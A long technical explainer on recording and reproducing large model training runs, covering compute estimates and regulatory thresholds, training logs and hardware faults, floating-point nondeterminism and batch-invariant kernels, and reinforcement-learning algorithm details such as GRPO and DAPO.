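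A container image is a file that packages a program with its libraries, so one hash can identify most of the software. The image usually does not include the GPU driver, which is installed on the host machine, so the driver version needs its own entry. Most of these entries also need dates, because a run that lasts months rarely finishes on exactly the machines and software versions it started with.

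### Estimating total operations

The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. For a language model, the standard estimate is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the weights) and D the number of training tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, which brings the total to six. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7×10¹⁰) × (1.5×10¹³) = 6.3×10²⁴ operations.

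A second, hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips, the running time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of published models, looks for the chip type, chip-hours and number format, and makes informed guesses when developers do not report them. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so a wrong guess about the format alone doubles or halves the estimate. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 4.4 million chip-hours, or 11 days on 16,000 chips. A developer with both estimates can compare them, and a large gap suggests a mistake or a lot of repeated work.

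For models that use only part of their weights for each token, N in the formula should count only the weights in use. The formula leaves out the operations that compare each token to earlier ones, whose number grows with the length of the text.

The bigger omissions from compute figures are failed runs, smaller experiments, synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning, all of which fall outside the final pretraining run. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations, and training on it takes another 6N. If the 70-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning and trains on all of them, this adds 2.8×10²⁴ operations, or 44% of the pretraining total. A compute figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states which of these activities it includes.

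*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a log that would record nearly all of this. It would include the GPU-hours, chip type and time window of every job on a company's chips. Entries for research jobs would also include the owner, code and datasets, any AI agent that launched the job, and any jobs or agents that the job launched. The company would convert the hours on different chips to one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimate how much capacity was idle.

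### Why the total matters

Some laws apply only above a certain amount of training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives two examples: the EU's AI Act, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of US rules from early 2025, with a threshold of 10²⁶. Training the 70-billion-parameter model above takes 9.1×10²⁴ operations, including reinforcement learning. Counting another 10²⁴ for synthetic data or abandoned runs would put it over the EU threshold, so whether a model exceeds a threshold can depend on what is counted. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Such trends are one reason why *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which defends these thresholds, also advises regulators to update them and combine them with other measures.

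Outsiders have often misjudged how much compute developers use. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a correction from a writer who had heard from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOPs model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes estimates for one xAI run that range from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOPs. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

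Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer gave a much lower figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan stated that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning, but readers learned this from a clarification on Twitter, which a forum user relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

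The word "most" in the statement means that the largest models may have used more, and Anthropic gave no figure for any single model. In the same forum thread, Vladimir Nesov revised his estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series, which had been 3×10²⁶. He now suspects that he guessed wrong about the number format, hardware efficiency and the number of training tokens per parameter. Readers can't tell from one upper bound which of these guesses was wrong, but they could from an infrastructure record that listed all three values.

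Total compute is also an imperfect basis for comparing models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises Kaplan's data on Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. These models predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, and warns that limits on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning. A record that covers only pretraining would omit the stage that made these models differ.

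Compute records can also help detect undisclosed training. If a company's log accounts for every GPU-hour, an auditor can compare the total with the capacity of its data centres, and any gap could be hidden work. Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat basic logging, but that further audit measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, a 6% error could still hide 60,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks at 40% of peak speed.

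The user backslashN called Anthropic's figures bad news for international agreements that rely on tracking compute, since small clusters are harder to find. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If a model needed 3×10²⁶ operations and better methods have since cut that to a third, a covert project would still need 10²⁶ operations, or about 32,000 H100s running for three months. A cluster that size is hard to hide, but much easier to hide than one ten times the size.

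### The log of a long run

A training log records how a run departed from the planned hardware, document order and learning rate schedule. An early public example is the logbook of OPT-175B, a model that Meta trained on about 1,000 GPUs over two months and released in 2022. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, recommends it for its detail on errors and how the team handled them. Meta's paper on the model reports at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures and the replacement of more than 100 machines. When the loss (the model's prediction error) began to rise uncontrollably, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate by hand.

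Failures became more frequent as clusters grew. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs and in 2024 reported 466 interruptions over 54 days. Of these, 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours. Engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, so the log of a run like this is mostly machine-written.

After a crash, the run resumes from its last full checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. With a checkpoint every half hour, a crash wastes 15 minutes of training on average, so at Llama 3's rate of failure a run would repeat about 8% of its work. The 6ND estimate excludes the repeated operations, although the chips performed them and used electricity to do so. For each restart, the log should record the last completed step, the hash of the checkpoint, the position in the data, the cause and the nodes that engineers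 replaced.

Developers sometimes skip training data deliberately. When the loss of Google's 2022 model PaLM spiked, its developers restarted from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches. To test whether the skipped data alone caused the spikes, they later trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, and no spike appeared. The spikes came from a combination of particular data and a particular state of the model. To investigate a spike, a researcher therefore needs both the list of skipped batches and the checkpoint from just before the spike, but routine clean-up often deletes old checkpoints.

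Changes made by hand are the easiest to lose. An engineer who halves the learning rate because the loss looks wrong should record the step, the old and new values and the reason. Someone repeating the run on healthy machines may never see the problem that prompted the change, but still has to make the same change at the same step to get the same model. The log should also show which changes came from AI agents, since agents now start some training jobs. Dean and Larsen's log therefore identifies the agent that launched each job.

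### Chips that return wrong numbers

Unlike a crash, *silent data corruption* raises no error. A chip returns a wrong number, and training continues with it. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) explains that the error-correcting codes in memory chips cannot catch errors that arise during a calculation. The usual causes are ageing parts and manufacturing defects, some of which show only at certain temperatures or under heavy load. Ma and colleagues report that Meta attributed six of its Llama 3 interruptions to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

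Ma and colleagues measured how faulty hardware affects training. A cloud company lent them 15 nodes that had failed its production tests. They paired each with a healthy node and trained identical models on both, using software that fixes the order of every operation, so any difference between the two models had to come from the faulty chips.

In pretraining, the loss on the faulty nodes was almost identical to the loss on the healthy ones, but their weights drifted steadily away from the healthy nodes' weights. One faulty node calculated correctly for about 450 steps before its errors began. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six question-answering tasks. Most faulty nodes produced models about as accurate as those from healthy nodes, and their answers differed no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one task, a faulty node's loss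 spiked near the end of training, and the resulting model scored 0%, compared with 90.79% for the model from a healthy node.

Each model in these experiments ran entirely on one faulty node, which makes the effect look larger than it would be with one bad node among thousands. The experiments were also much shorter than a real pretraining run, so they may have missed later damage. Close monitoring also kept the chips less busy and made errors rarer. One node rarely made errors when the researchers checked every part of every layer, but made errors at every step when they checked less often.

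Other researchers inject faults to see which ones matter. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in the matrix multiplications of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. A 16-bit number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a fraction that sets its digits. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss, because they can greatly change the number's scale. According to *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), flipping exponent bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2*ʲ*, so a flip in bit 4 makes it 65,536 times larger.

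A fault's immediate effect on the loss can be a poor guide to its lasting harm. Xia and colleagues found that most faults in the model's predictions caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded. Faults in the *queries* and *keys*, the numbers that determine which earlier words influence the next one, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Altenbernd and colleagues had found that errors at the prediction stage did little lasting harm, and that most of the damage came from errors in calculating the weight updates. The two teams used different models and injected faults in different places, and Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values at a time. Neither study reproduced a natural failure rate, so they are better evidence about where to look for harmful faults than about how much damage to expect.

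A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the hardware worked. Test results for each node, together with a list of the steps it worked on, are better evidence. One test that cloud companies run is a short training job whose correct output they already know. Some of Ma and colleagues' nodes passed such tests at first and failed only after a period of training. A developer who finds such a node can look up the steps it has worked on since it last passed a test and return to a checkpoint saved before those steps.

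Repeating calculations during the run can catch errors sooner. Ma and colleagues found that checksums on matrix multiplications did not detect the faults reliably. They suggest a spare copy of the model that repeats a different group's work at each step. Altenbernd and colleagues flag suspicious weight updates and recompute the last step. Xia and colleagues calculate the queries and keys twice, compare short fingerprints of the results, and monitor the rest with less computation. Their method lengthened training by 1.65% to 6.76% on two models of about a billion parameters or fewer. The log should include each alarm with its node and step. Otherwise, an auditor who reruns part of the training and gets different weights can't tell whether the cause is a hardware fault or a false record.

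### Capturing the record automatically

This is too much to record by hand. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) presents yProv4ML, a library that developers call from their training code to save settings such as the learning rate, measurements such as the loss, power use and GPU activity, and files such as checkpoints and source code. The library writes them in W3C PROV, a standard format for recording which process used or produced each item, so that other programs can read them. The team used it on the Frontier supercomputer while training models of satellite images on up to 128 GPUs.

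A record's size depends heavily on the file format. One record took 39.82 MB as text and 2.35 MB with its measurements in a binary format. Padovani and colleagues describe the library's overhead as minimal but do not report how much it slows training.

Storing these measurements should be affordable even for very large runs. Ten four-byte measurements from each of 16,000 GPUs, saved every ten seconds for 54 days, would take up about 300 GB, less than a third of one full checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model. The commercial service Weights & Biases reduces the load on the cluster by sending logs straight to the cloud, so another company holds them.

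The yProv4ML library can automatically record that the learning rate changed at step 40,000, but an engineer still has to add the reason. Users could not yet rerun an experiment from its record alone, but Padovani and colleagues hope to make this possible.

### Which details to publish

Developers have reasonable security grounds for withholding part of the record. Exact driver and library versions show an attacker which known flaws to try, a network map shows where the weights are likely to be stored, and container images sometimes contain passwords by mistake. Few outsiders would benefit from these details, because few have the hardware for an exact rebuild.

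The case for secrecy is much weaker for the type and number of chips, numerical formats, running time and total operations. These details are of little use to an intruder, and outsiders need them to check a compute claim. Software versions become less sensitive once the developer has replaced them, so the developer can publish them later. Until then, an auditor can inspect them under restriction.

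Commercial secrecy is a separate reason to withhold information, and developers should not present it as security. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how an auditor can handle such withholding. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Their agreement let METR say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

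Anthropic has proposed regularly publishing one part of the infrastructure record, how it divides its compute between different uses. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on this division and plans for outside evaluators to monitor them with access to Anthropic's internal systems and data.

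## Why the same run can give different numbers

A rerun with the same seeds, documents and software can give different results even when the chips have no faults, mainly because seeds do not fix the order in which the chips add numbers.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits. The 32-bit format, FP32, keeps 24 binary digits, so near 10⁸ it can represent only every eighth whole number. Adding 1 to 10⁸ gives 10⁸ again, because the computer rounds the answer to the nearest number it can store. In this arithmetic,

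(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

Ordinary addition is *associative*, which means that regrouping the terms never changes the total. Floating-point addition on computers is not associative. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, gives an extreme example in which adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

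Language models usually run in a coarser 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps eight significant binary digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition can change a total, using the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, BF16 values are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is less than half the gap. FP32 gives the same total in both orders.

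### What changes the order

A model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result is a sum of thousands of products. A GPU program that carries out one such operation is called a *kernel*. How the kernel divides the work among the GPU's cores determines the order in which the products are added.

Suppose an entry is the sum of eight products, a through h. One core could add them from left to right. If there are too few entries to keep all the cores busy, the kernel may give a through d to one core and e through h to another, then add the two partial sums. This *split reduction* computes (a + b + c + d) + (e + f + g + h), which can round differently from the left-to-right sum.

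Whether a kernel splits its sums often depends on the batch size, which varies because servers process many users' requests together. A large batch keeps every core busy without splitting, but a small one may need splitting to do so. The reply to one request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason why nearly all online models give varying replies at temperature 0.

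In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) say a computation has *batch invariance* if, on fixed hardware and software, a request's output is identical to the bit regardless of the size of the batch it is processed in, the batch's other contents and the request's position in it. Batch invariance therefore does not guarantee the same output on a different GPU. They found that 19 of 83 published kernels written by AI agents lacked this property. The usual correctness tests miss the fault because they accept small numerical errors.

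*Atomic additions* let many cores add to one total in whatever order they finish, so tiny differences in timing change the sum even if the input and batch stay the same. Thinking Machines Lab points out that generating text normally involves no atomic additions, although engineers often blamed them for varying replies. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time. Atomic additions matter more in training, where common software uses them to calculate how to adjust the attention layers, the parts of a model that relate each token to earlier ones.

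The number of chips also changes the order in which numbers are added. With tensor parallelism, moving from two chips to four regroups the sums inside each layer. Batch-invariant kernels on each chip do not prevent this. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-8B problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They used the same seeds in 12 setups, which combined four chip counts with three batch sizes. With ordinary kernels, the 12 setups gave 12 different outputs for every problem. With batch-invariant kernels, they still gave 7.87 different outputs per problem on average.

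A different type of GPU can change both the order and the rounding, because the matrix units of different Nvidia generations round in different, undocumented ways. Software also picks different kernels for different chips, often by timing several candidates and keeping the fastest. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran one such search on three GPU types, and it picked the same kernel on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the choice for one shape in nine. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), even a driver update can change the bits, because the driver sometimes translates a kernel into machine code when the kernel loads.

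At temperatures above 0, the random draws can also depend on the batch. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that the standard sampling function in PyTorch, a common software framework, does not give repeatable draws when requests share a batch. The serving program SGLang avoids this by computing each request's random noise from that request's seed.

### How one token changes the rest

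At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest probability. Rounding differences shift the probabilities slightly, which changes the choice only when the top two tokens nearly tie. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model in one setup gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have" instead. Each word becomes part of the input for the next one, so the two replies then diverge. When Gond and colleagues reran 350 requests under changing batch sizes, replies often matched for hundreds of tokens, but most differed again almost immediately after the first mismatch.

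Cooper and colleagues estimated how often switching GPUs should flip a token, so that the second most likely token becomes the most likely. They define the margin *g* as the difference between the natural logarithms of the top two tokens' probabilities. A margin of 0.1 means the top token is about 10% more likely than the second. The shift Δ is how much *g* changes between two GPUs. A token flips only if the shift is larger than the margin and favours the second token.

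About 1% of positions had margins below 0.1. For smaller margins, the share of positions with a margin below *x* was roughly ρ*x*, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. Since half of the shifts favour the leading token, the chance of a flip at one position is approximately

p ≈ ½ρΔ,

and the chance of at least one flip in a reply of L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. The median shift in BF16 was 0.063. With ρ = 0.1, this gives a 0.3% chance per token and about a 95% chance for a reply of 1,000 tokens. When the software calculated in FP32, the median shift between two of the GPUs was 0.000018, which gives a chance below 0.1% for the whole reply. Predictions from the measured distributions were typically about 1.5 times the observed rates. Ten times more precision makes flips ten times rarer, but no level of precision rules them out, because margins can be arbitrarily small.

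### How much results vary

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. The model wrote 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

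Such differences can also change test scores. Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 setups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In BF16 at temperature 0, the AIME score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups. The best and worst scores must therefore have been at least 17 points apart, although later papers often cite the result as a variation of up to 9%. The length of the model's replies had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

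AIME has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 math problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. In FP32, it was 0.12 points on the larger set and zero on AIME. Models that did not write long reasoning varied by less than two points on AIME, partly because shorter replies give fewer chances for a flip. None of these experiments tested refusals, so they do not show how often rounding changes a safety verdict.

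Some differences that look numerical come from changes in the input rather than from the hardware. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.2's chat template, which adds standard text around each request, inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the same request became a different input, and up to 37.6% of the outputs that should have matched did not. Developers should therefore save the complete text the model received as well as the user's request.

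Nondeterminism can also disappear at some input lengths. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on inputs of different lengths. Adding other requests to the batch changed the gap between the top two tokens at about 54% of positions with 256-token inputs, but at none with 512-token inputs. A developer who tested only the longer inputs would wrongly conclude that the system was batch-invariant, so a measured flip rate is hard to interpret without the input length and batch size.

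### The mismatch in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, two programs usually run the same weights. A fast serving program generates the replies, and a training program then calculates how likely the model was to generate them and adjusts the weights. The two programs use different kernels and often different numbers of chips, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

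The basic training method changes the weights in proportion to the average of

R(a) × ∇ log π_train(a),

where *a* is text that the serving program wrote, R(a) is its reward, π_train(a) is the probability that the training program assigns to it, and ∇ denotes the direction in which the weights should move to make the text more likely. This average is correct only if both programs assign the same probabilities. Otherwise, the model learns from text that a slightly different model wrote. According to Zhang and colleagues, the problem is much worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a small difference can select another subnetwork.

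One remedy, called *importance weighting*, is to multiply each term by π_train(a)/π_serve(a), the ratio of the two probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab compared three runs that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Without a correction, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly with importance weighting, and also without it when both programs gave bit-for-bit identical results.

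Zhang and colleagues found a benefit even where training did not collapse. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. It solved 73% of test problems on the first try when the two programs matched exactly, 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary kernels. The comparison used one small model and one dataset, and it does not show whether importance weighting would have closed the gap with less computation.

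The record of a reinforcement learning run should therefore include the serving program's version, number format and chip count, and the probabilities it assigned to the tokens it generated. Without those probabilities, nobody can measure the mismatch afterwards. The replies are also training data, so a flipped token changes what the model learns from in every later step.

### Remedies and their costs

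The simplest remedy is higher precision, but Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of replies differed across setups.

Cooper and colleagues used 32-bit calculation and a fixed order of addition in the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Those layers gave identical bits on all three GPU types. In tests of whole models, one reply still differed because the attention kernel did not use a fixed order. The method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, which is itself slower than ordinary 16-bit inference.

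Batch-invariant kernels keep 16-bit arithmetic and always group a sum in the same way, even when another grouping would be faster. SGLang adopted them within weeks, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. Published estimates of their cost differ widely because they measure different things:

| Workload | Who measured it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
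| Matrix multiplication alone, original kernels | Thinking Machines Lab | about 20% less speed |
| 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens, 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU | Thinking Machines Lab | 42 seconds instead of 26 (55 before improving the attention kernel) |
| Matrix multiplication alone, same kernels, one layer of Llama 3.1 8B | Gond and colleagues | 63% less peak speed |
| Large sets of requests, SGLang's deterministic mode | Gond and colleagues | 24–36% fewer tokens per second |
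| Qwen3-8B on four chips, SGLang's batch-invariant kernels | Zhang and colleagues | 10–33% more time |

Later papers describe the original kernels as losing 20% of performance or as making inference twice as slow. The first figure covers only matrix multiplication, compared with Nvidia's cuBLAS library. The second roughly matches the 55-second result for the whole workload before the improvement. Thinking Machines Lab had put little effort into speed, so neither figure shows how fast such kernels could become.

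To make results independent of the number of chips, Zhang and colleagues add numbers in a fixed tree. For eight products, the order is always

((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h)).

One chip can compute the whole tree, two chips can compute half each, and four can compute one pair each. The chips then combine their results in the tree's order. Together with batch-invariant kernels, this gave identical outputs in every setup and made inference 22% to 63% slower than ordinary BF16. The tree alone accounted for 5 to 30 percentage points of that slowdown. Better compilers may reduce it. Yang and colleagues built tree-ordered sums into a compiler, and 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10% of their speed without a fixed order.

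Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates text with the fast kernels and checks it afterwards. For example, if token 1 is confirmed and the fast kernels have generated tokens 2, 3 and 4, the checker runs all four through the model together and produces its own tokens 2 to 5. It always processes tokens in groups of a fixed size so that the order of addition stays the same. If only token 2 matches, the system keeps it, uses the checker's token 3 and discards the rest. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with the checker's, so that rounding differences do not carry over into later tokens.

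LLM-42's main advantage is that it has to check only the requests that need exact repetition. When one request in a batch of 11 needed it, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch from 931 tokens per second to 415, while LLM-42 ran at 911. Even when every request needed checking, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads. These measurements come from one 8-billion-parameter model. The prototype briefly pauses all requests during a check, and LLM-42 does not make different types of GPU produce the same results.

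### Determinism in DeepSeek-V4

The methods above mostly cover inference, but DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes kernels that are deterministic and batch-invariant throughout pretraining, post-training and inference, for models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS, which is not batch-invariant, with its own library, DeepGEMM, and dropped split reductions in most matrix multiplications. For attention, it wrote two kernels that add numbers in the same order. One uses a single core for each sequence, and the other spreads a sequence over several cores when some would otherwise be idle.

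Training needed further changes in the backward pass, the stage that calculates how to adjust the weights. In the attention layers, many cores had used atomic additions to update a shared total. DeepSeek-AI gave each core its own buffer, an area of memory for its partial sums, and added these sums in a fixed order. In the mixture-of-experts layers, chips had competed for positions when they sent data to the same buffer. The new software fixes the order of the tokens beforehand and keeps data from different chips in separate buffers.

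DeepSeek-AI wanted determinism mainly for debugging. If the loss spikes, engineers can repeat the same steps, get the same spike and look for its numerical cause. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overall slowdown as minimal but gives no figure for it. It states that the new matrix multiplication matches or beats standard split reductions in most major cases. The kernels show that determinism is feasible at this scale.

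### Exact reruns or error bars

Engineers disagree about whether exact repetition is worth this effort. Thinking Machines Lab calls it "defeatism" to accept a little more randomness on the grounds that models are random anyway, because engineers can find and remove the causes, and small unexplained differences may be real bugs. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty add some support: an operation that varied with batch size on Nvidia GPUs gave identical bits on Apple chips, so the variation comes from how engineers wrote the software.

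Gond and colleagues argue that most requests do not need exact repetition and that creative tasks benefit from variety. They would reserve exact repetition for uses such as evaluations, safety audits and regression tests, which check that an update has not broken anything. For evaluations, Yuan and colleagues instead recommend sampling several replies per question at a temperature above 0, if resources allow, and reporting the average score with error bars. If resources allow only one run at temperature 0, they recommend using FP32.

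Repeating each problem more times reduced the numerical noise. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, the standard deviation of the average AIME score across six setups fell from 1.72 points with 16 tries per problem to 0.37 points with 64.

For a claim about a rate, such as "the model refuses 98% of harmful requests", error bars are better evidence than an exact rerun, which repeats the accidents of one setup. If a near-tie produces a refusal on one type of GPU, a deterministic test will produce that refusal every time, although the model might comply on another type. The lack of variation can make the 98% look more certain than it is. The record should include results from several seeds and, where possible, several hardware setups. The same applies to attack success rates, which also vary between attempts.

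Exact reruns are much more useful for checking a claim that nothing changed. Suppose a developer replaces its serving software after the safety tests and says that the old results still apply. If the old and new software give bit-for-bit identical outputs on a few thousand test requests, that is strong evidence for the claim. If rounding differs, the developer has to compare the rates of harmful replies, and would need about 14,000 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5%. Exact reruns also matter for checking training records, because a small false entry could otherwise be mistaken for rounding error.

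The judge model is an easy place to start making results repeatable, because its input is a saved reply. A developer can run it on fixed hardware with batch-invariant kernels so that it gives the same verdict whenever an auditor rescores the log. This removes one reason for two people to get different rates from the same replies, though the verdict may still be wrong.

An investigator usually doesn't need an exact rerun to study a single harmful reply. With the weights and the saved tokens, they can run those tokens through the model again and see how probable each one was. Rounding may change the last digits, but the probabilities still show whether the token that turned the reply harmful was nearly tied with another or strongly favored. An exact rerun is necessary when the fault may depend on the batch, as with a kernel bug that appears only at certain batch sizes. In that case, the server's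 log has to include the batch size at each step.

Outside testers who reach a model only through the internet cannot see or control the batch size, the number of chips or the kernels. Unless the developer offers a deterministic mode, these testers have to rely on repeated requests.

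## Training algorithms: settings, rewards and mistakes

Repeatable arithmetic is useful only if the calculation to repeat is known. The algorithm record describes that calculation, covering the network's design, the error or reward used to train it, and every setting and decision made in the process. It takes up far less space than the data record, since much of it fits in the code and a few configuration files. But papers and model reports describe the algorithm mostly in prose, and the details they omit can determine the result.

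### What to record at each stage

At every stage, a developer should record the architecture, loss function, schedule, optimizer, other hyperparameters, seeds and a hash of the code. The *architecture* is the layout of the network, such as the number and width of its layers. The *loss function* is the formula for the error that training is meant to reduce, and the *schedule* sets how the learning rate rises and falls over the run. The hash has to cover the code that ran, including edits an engineer made on the cluster and never saved to the shared version.

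Reinforcement learning has the most details to record. Its *reward function* scores a reply using one or more *graders*. A grader can be a short program that compares an answer with the correct one, or a *preference model*, which estimates how much people would like a reply.

| Stage | What to record | Details that are easy to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | architecture, loss function, optimizer, schedule, batch size, seeds | changes that engineers made during the run |
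| Supervised fine-tuning | starting checkpoint, number of passes, settings | whether the loss covers the user's requests or only the replies |
| Preference training | pairs of replies, who or what chose between them | the instructions the choosers followed, the treatment of ties |
| Reinforcement learning | tasks, reward code, graders and their versions, replies per task | what text each grader could see, what happens to replies that run too long |
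| Selection | every checkpoint tested, the tests, the rule for choosing | abandoned runs and the reasons for dropping them |

The last row matters because picking the best of many scores inflates the result. Suppose a developer saves 20 equally good checkpoints and tests each once, on a test whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 20 scores will on average be about 9 points above the true level. In safety tests, the checkpoint with the lowest measured rate of harmful replies likewise probably has a higher true rate. Dropping whole runs after seeing their scores also inflates the result. A reader can estimate this bias only if the developer lists everything it tested. A fresh test of the chosen checkpoint would avoid the bias.

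### Details that prose leaves out

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also applied the R1 approach to an open base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and reported a score of 47 on AIME 2024. *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes an attempt to match this result. The team first trained the same base model with a plain version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a published training method, and the resulting model scored 30.

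For each problem, GRPO has the model write a group of replies and gives each one a reward. The *advantage* of reply *i* determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r is the list of rewards in the group and std is their standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 replies are correct, and a correct reply earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so each correct reply has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

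A programmer could write this part from the description alone. The team then made five changes, one after another, and measured the score after each:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore replies cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + allow larger increases in a token's probability | 38 |
| + penalise overlong replies gradually | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
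| + skip problems where all replies are right or all are wrong | 50 |

Two of the changes concern length. The software cuts off replies that reach the length limit, and by default the reward function penalized them, so training discouraged sound reasoning that ran too long. The team first left these replies out of the weight updates. It then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and rises to 1 at 20,480, so a reply of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

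GRPO also limits how far training can move a token's probability before the model writes new replies, commonly to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the upper limit has no effect on a token at 0.9, because a 20% increase would exceed 1. Unlikely tokens therefore stayed unlikely, and the model soon wrote nearly identical replies to some problems. Raising the upper limit to 28% kept the replies more varied.

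The token weights changed because the team averaged the loss differently. Plain GRPO averages the loss within each reply and then across replies, so a token in a 10,000-token reply counts a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token reply. The team averaged over all tokens at once, so every token counts equally. The phrase "we average the loss" in a paper could describe either method.

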